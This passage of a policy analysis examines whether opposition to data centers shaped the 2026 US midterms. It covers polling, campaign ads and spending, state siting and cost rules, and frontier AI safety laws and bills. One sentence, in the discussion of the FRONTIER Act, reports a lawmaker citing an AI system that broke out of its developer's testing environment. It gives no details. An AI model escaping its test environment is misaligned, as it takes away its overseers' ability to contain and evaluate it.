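Most of this conflict comes from the difference between asking voters to rate several factors and asking them to name the most important issue. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% data centers. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues that highly. An issue that ranks fourth or fifth for most people will score close to zero when they can name only one.

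TrueDot's experiment shows that factor ratings also depend heavily on wording. The firm randomly split its sample and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first group and 33% in the second. OpenAI paid for the poll and has an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless they have an easy way to say it didn't.

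Another explanation, offered by Reason, is that voters were counting data centers as part of the cost of living. Lundry likewise calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. Voters can also reject a data center directly, which they can't do with grocery prices. TrueDot's poll gives this explanation some support, since higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centers at 23%, ahead of AI harms and grid strain at 15% each. But about three-quarters of respondents gave some other answer, and in the Salata Institute survey, expected quality of life mattered more than electricity prices. Some of the issue's weight is probably counted under the cost of living, but not most of it. A pollster could check by asking people who name the cost of living which costs they have in mind.

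Data centers could also matter to voters without helping them choose between candidates who both oppose data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that candidates in both parties were increasingly running ads against data centers by August 2026. In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers backed a one-year moratorium but lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who had also campaigned against data centers. *‘People really effing hate data centers’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both candidates for governor of Ohio proposed moratoriums. This agreement might help explain Cygnal's 1%, because people asked what drove their vote may skip an issue on which the candidates agreed. It would explain NBC's 3% less well, because that question was about the country rather than the vote.

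The agreement was also incomplete. Trump kept praising data centers, and members of Congress had records that were hard to disown. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored a bill to stop data centers from passing grid costs on to households, but his opponent could still attack him for the deals he had worked on as lieutenant governor.

People can rank an issue low and still want regulation. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Job fears are harder to find in the results. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard young union members worry about what AI would do to their careers, but he said he didn't think there was yet a robust set of policies to offer them.

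### Candidates, ads and money

Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won in difficult states. Sherrod Brown beat Husted by about five points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). These examples do not include any Democrats who ran on the same message and lost.

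Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The result needs to be compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of the Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, you would expect about 13 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if nobody cared about AI.

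Party differences make the comparison even harder. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, so any election that goes badly for Republicans will mostly remove supporters of data centers. Some of the losers were also vulnerable for other reasons. Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, for example, had won her previous race by fewer than 1,000 votes.

However, Democrats who put data centers at the front of their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to figures that Dave Vorland posted on X and Reason cites. The ads may not be the cause, because Democrats in Republican-leaning areas have more reason to pick an issue that many Republicans agree on, and they would probably do worse than Democrats in safer seats whatever their ads said. Reason suggests instead that the ads failed to set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against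 data centers. Before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly, which is consistent with the ads having little effect.

The AI industry's political spending doesn't seem to have helped its preferred candidates much. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, a Republican senator who had received $4.5 million in AI money lost to Annie Andrews, whose ads called the senator "Data Center Darline".

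On the other side, Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek. Win rates are weak evidence of whether either side's spending worked, because a group can improve its record by backing safe candidates, and a loser might have lost by more without the help. But Democratic strategists could have spent all of the $140 million on ads about grocery prices or health care, so their choice suggests that data centers were a salient issue for politicians, though not necessarily for voters.

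### Whether data centers changed the outcome

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and flipped at least five governorships. University of Massachusetts researchers writing in Talking Points Memo suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have contributed. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. A Hart Research exit poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

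CBS News also reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and concludes that the opposition helped the party. But 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center, compared with 62% of Republicans, so opponents would lean Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote. Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

There were many other reasons for Republicans to lose. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* showed Democrats leading the race for Congress 53% to 42%, with Trump's approval at 39%. CBS News (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy. Even Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic victory, though few people predicted its size.

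The general swing seems enough to explain why Democrats won Congress, but data centers could still have decided a few close races. Each voter who switches parties changes the margin by two votes, so data centers would account for Brown's entire five-point lead if they caused about 2.5% of Ohio voters to switch from Husted to him. That is possible in a state with so many local fights, but it would be a large effect for an issue that 3% of voters nationally rank first, especially since many of those voters were probably Democrats already.

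A precinct-level study could give a better answer by comparing precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts farther away in the same statewide race, where everyone chose between the same candidates. If the issue affected votes, the nearby precincts should have voted much like the others before developers announced the project, then swung further toward the candidate who opposed data centers. The extra swing should shrink with distance and be small or absent in races where both candidates wanted a moratorium.

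That comparison would miss the effect of electricity bills, which rise across a utility's whole territory rather than just near the data center. To measure that effect, researchers could compare neighboring precincts served by different utilities whose rates had risen by different amounts. For Congress, they could compare Republican incumbents who had similar districts, previous margins and opponents but different records on data centers. If the supporters of data centers lost more votes, that would show that the issue mattered. It would explain their defeats only if the difference was also larger than the margins by which they lost.

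## What governments have done, and whether it serves AI safety

Governments began responding to these grievances well before the midterms. They have adopted many siting and cost rules, which cover where developers may build data centers and who pays for their power, but have done much less about jobs. Three states have also adopted model safety rules, which cover the testing, disclosure, incident reporting or release of the most advanced AI models. Anger about data centers probably had little to do with these safety rules.

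### Siting and cost rules

State legislators introduced more than 200 data center bills in 2025 and enacted more than 40, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation* (2026). In 2026 they introduced over 300, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from a think tank that studies state budgets. Counts for particular measures come from several trackers:

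| Measure | Bills introduced | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria, bans and other restrictions | no count | more than 100 local governments |
| Statewide moratorium | 15 states | New York, by executive order |
| Large users pay for their own infrastructure | 27 states | at least 8 states |
| Limits on tax breaks | at least 25 states | 8 states |

The count of 15 states comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, as cited by the North Dakota Legislature, and the count of 27 comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills.

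Most local moratoria are pauses while officials write development standards, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). But cities can extend these pauses. Six days after the midterms, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 to extend its moratorium until June 30, 2027, as Greenwood reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). Until then, the city won't accept the rezoning and permit applications that a data center needs.

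On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul halted new projects that need more than 50 megawatts (MW) while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The halt lasts up to a year. State legislators had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20 MW threshold. Maine's legislature also passed a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, partly because of a $550 million redevelopment project in the town of Jay.

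Other governors have preferred to set conditions on data centers rather than halt them. In Pennsylvania, Josh Shapiro's August order offers faster review to developers of large data centers who pay the full cost of the power plants and lines that serve them. No project gets a state permit until local governments have approved it, which McGuireWoods considers effectively a local veto. The firm also describes an August order by Texas governor Greg Abbott as a moratorium on new grid connections during an audit, but MultiState says he did not propose a data center moratorium.

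More halts may follow. About 40% of planned US data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity...* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). Those states include Ohio, Georgia, Michigan and Texas.

Large-load tariffs deal with cost rather than location. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered one for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. For up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up, a new data center above 25 MW must pay each month for at least 85% of the capacity it has reserved. A developer that reserves 100 MW but needs only 60 still pays for 85, so the utility can recover most of the cost of the lines it built without charging other customers. A developer that cancels early owes an exit fee.

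AEP Ohio's long contracts for its lines protect households only from network charges. The company delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so the contracts don't affect the wholesale and capacity prices that data centers push up across the region. Laws elsewhere are often broader. According to McWard's *Data Centers Electricity Payments* (2026), Utah requires large users to pay all the incremental costs of serving them. ION Analytics reports that Alabama has a similar rule for data centers of 150 MW or more.

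Tax breaks have proved harder to remove. Forty states subsidize data centers, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, and Texas and Virginia each give up more than $1 billion a year. CBPP reports that only Maine repealed all its data center subsidies in 2026. Governors in Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies, a step that is easier to reverse than a law.

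The White House has relied on a voluntary promise. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need, and to pay for new delivery infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity. But the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) contains no penalties and leaves rates to negotiation with utilities and states. It is also hard to check whether the companies add new supply, because they can take credit for power plants that someone would have built anyway. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously passed a bill to write ratepayer protections into federal law.

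### Job rules

The few rules about jobs mostly involve collecting information. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026, also included a provision on disclosing AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. When they announced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, the list of requirements did not include that provision. Disclosure alone would not prevent layoffs or support people who lose their jobs.

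Legislators elsewhere have also said little about supporting displaced workers. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords to find speeches that might concern AI, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to classify the responses speakers proposed. The model's judgments of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

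Speakers mostly wanted to encourage AI. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of the responses they mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation, which includes unemployment insurance, redistribution and basic income, was only 2.3%. Work came up in a growing share of speeches about AI, from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026, but that was still only about 0.6% of all speeches. American speakers leaned strongly toward seeing AI as an opportunity for workers. The study covers only lower houses, so it leaves out the Senate, and it ends before most of the 2026 campaign.

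One reason for the lack of job rules may be that layoffs give voters no obvious decision to fight. Residents can pressure the council that issues a data center's permit, but a company doesn't need anyone's permission to stop hiring beginners. Researchers still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated, which also makes it harder to design a rule or decide who should receive help.

### Model safety rules

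The laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted on the most advanced AI models center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

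Three federal proposals would go further, but none was law as of December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding safety standards. The White House's AI task force has given developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

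### Whether economic grievances moved the safety rules

The first two state laws were under way before public opinion turned against data centers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In July, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the recommendations of an expert group that California's governor had convened, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A month later, Heatmap still found slightly more voters in favor of a nearby data center than against one.

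The Illinois law and the federal bills came later, so their dates alone can't rule out an influence. But the federal effort began partly as an extension of the state laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the June draft as making the California, New York and Illinois rules national. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the draft.

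The six sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act gave similar reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). They cited catastrophic risk, American leadership and the need for one national standard. Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. None mentioned electricity bills, data centers or jobs, even though Hochul had announced New York's moratorium nine days earlier.

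Press releases give only the reasons that sponsors want to publicize. Other members could still be willing to listen because their constituents are angry. Hearing transcripts would be a better test, because members choose their own questions. If economic grievances drive the interest in model safety, members should often bring up electricity bills or layoffs when they question witnesses about advanced models, and members from districts with data center disputes should do so most often.

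The locations of model safety laws also give little support to the idea that local anger over data centers produces them. Virginia, Texas, Ohio and Georgia have had some of the most prominent data center fights, but none is among the three states with such laws. California has one, although it added comparatively few data centers. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act about seven months before she halted data centers, and Illinois paused its tax incentives in the same month that SB 315 became law. These three states may simply be more willing to regulate technology companies in general.

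Warnings from inside the AI companies explain the stronger federal bills more directly. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged afterward, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the AI policy window felt "wide open" by October 19.

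Putting government evaluators inside companies makes sense as a response to people who say the companies can't be trusted to police themselves, though it would not lower electricity bills. But the warnings did not start the federal effort, which was already public in June. A Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models had leaked by September 14, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

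The midterms may have had more effect on whether federal rules override state ones. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and the September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The resignations and the elections both fell between September and December, so timing can't separate their effects. But Democrats about to control Congress have less reason to give up state laws for Republican votes. Data centers could have contributed by helping Democrats win, but only to the extent that they decided seats.

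### The Sanders bill

A few proposals combine the economic and safety demands. The most ambitious is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. McGuireWoods describes this as a pause for environmental and economic studies, but the conditions in the bill are much broader. The halt would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

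- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things;
- workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of affected communities.

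The moratorium would end only if all the conditions were met and Congress explicitly ended it. A law like the MONITOR Act would meet at most the first condition, and a strong ratepayer law would meet only part of the third. Safety advocates, unions and ratepayers therefore have a reason to support one another's demands. The halt could also last indefinitely, since it is hard to imagine a law that reliably prevents AI from displacing workers.

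The bill's findings are mostly about AI itself. They include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and executives' predictions of mass job losses. Electricity use comes up only once, in a passage about a Louisiana data center.

As a safety measure, the bill has two large gaps. Companies could keep training and releasing models in existing data centers during the halt without new approval. The future approval system would cover products before release, so it might not apply to a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

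The bill is also very unlikely to pass. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called it "all but certain to fail", and S&P Global (2026) wrote that its broad scope and vague plan "suggest theatrics". The midterms did little to change its chances, since only 16% of the winning congressional candidates supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

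### Allies or a diversion

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who introduced the House version, see a moratorium on data centers as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office. State pauses could have a similar but weaker effect. Analysts expect the new governors to slow construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026), and AI advocates fear that New York's pause will embolden Democrats elsewhere, as Long and Webb reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026).

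But building fewer data centers would not slow the most advanced models by the same amount. A company short of servers can reserve the ones it has for its best models and cut back on less important services. Developers can also move, as Tract did in Arizona, and about 60% of planned capacity is outside the states whose new governors promised a halt.

The Trump administration worries about construction moving abroad. In the pledge proclamation, Trump argues that data centers and AI development "must occur here at home" so that Americans do not come to rely on foreign industries. Moving construction abroad could also affect safety, because American regulators would find it harder to inspect data centers in other countries. The Sanders bill addresses this risk by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. But the ban would not stop countries from using chips they make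 themselves, and a state acting alone has no similar tool.

Industry also argues that data centers bring jobs, tax revenue and cheaper power. Watten and colleagues found that when a state's commercial and industrial electricity sales rose by 10%, residential rates were about 1% lower. They take this as evidence against the idea that households widely subsidize businesses. However, the finding is a correlation from years when the grid had more spare capacity. CBPP accepts that data centers can bring benefits, but argues that tax breaks and private deals with utility regulators often undermine those benefits.

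A bigger problem for the alliance is that the bodies with power over data centers have little power over AI models. A town council can refuse a rezoning, but it can't test an advanced model or require a company to report incidents. Edmond can end its pause after adopting land-use rules, and a developer in Pennsylvania can meet the state's conditions by paying for power lines and winning local approval. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests some opponents would accept a data center in exchange for AI safety rules, but only Congress and perhaps a few large states could offer that trade.

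Data center politics could also take attention away from model safety. Hashim makes a related argument that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October could forestall stronger regulation if Congress passed it while interest was high. A ratepayer law could do the same if members treated it as their answer to public anger about AI. There is little sign of this so far. The House committee approved the ratepayer bill two days before the FRONTIER Act's introduction, and stronger safety bills followed within five months.

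Seven large companies have offered to pay for their own power, but this doesn't restrict what they build. If they keep that promise and bills stop rising, many of the people now opposing data centers could lose interest, and safety advocates would lose them as allies.
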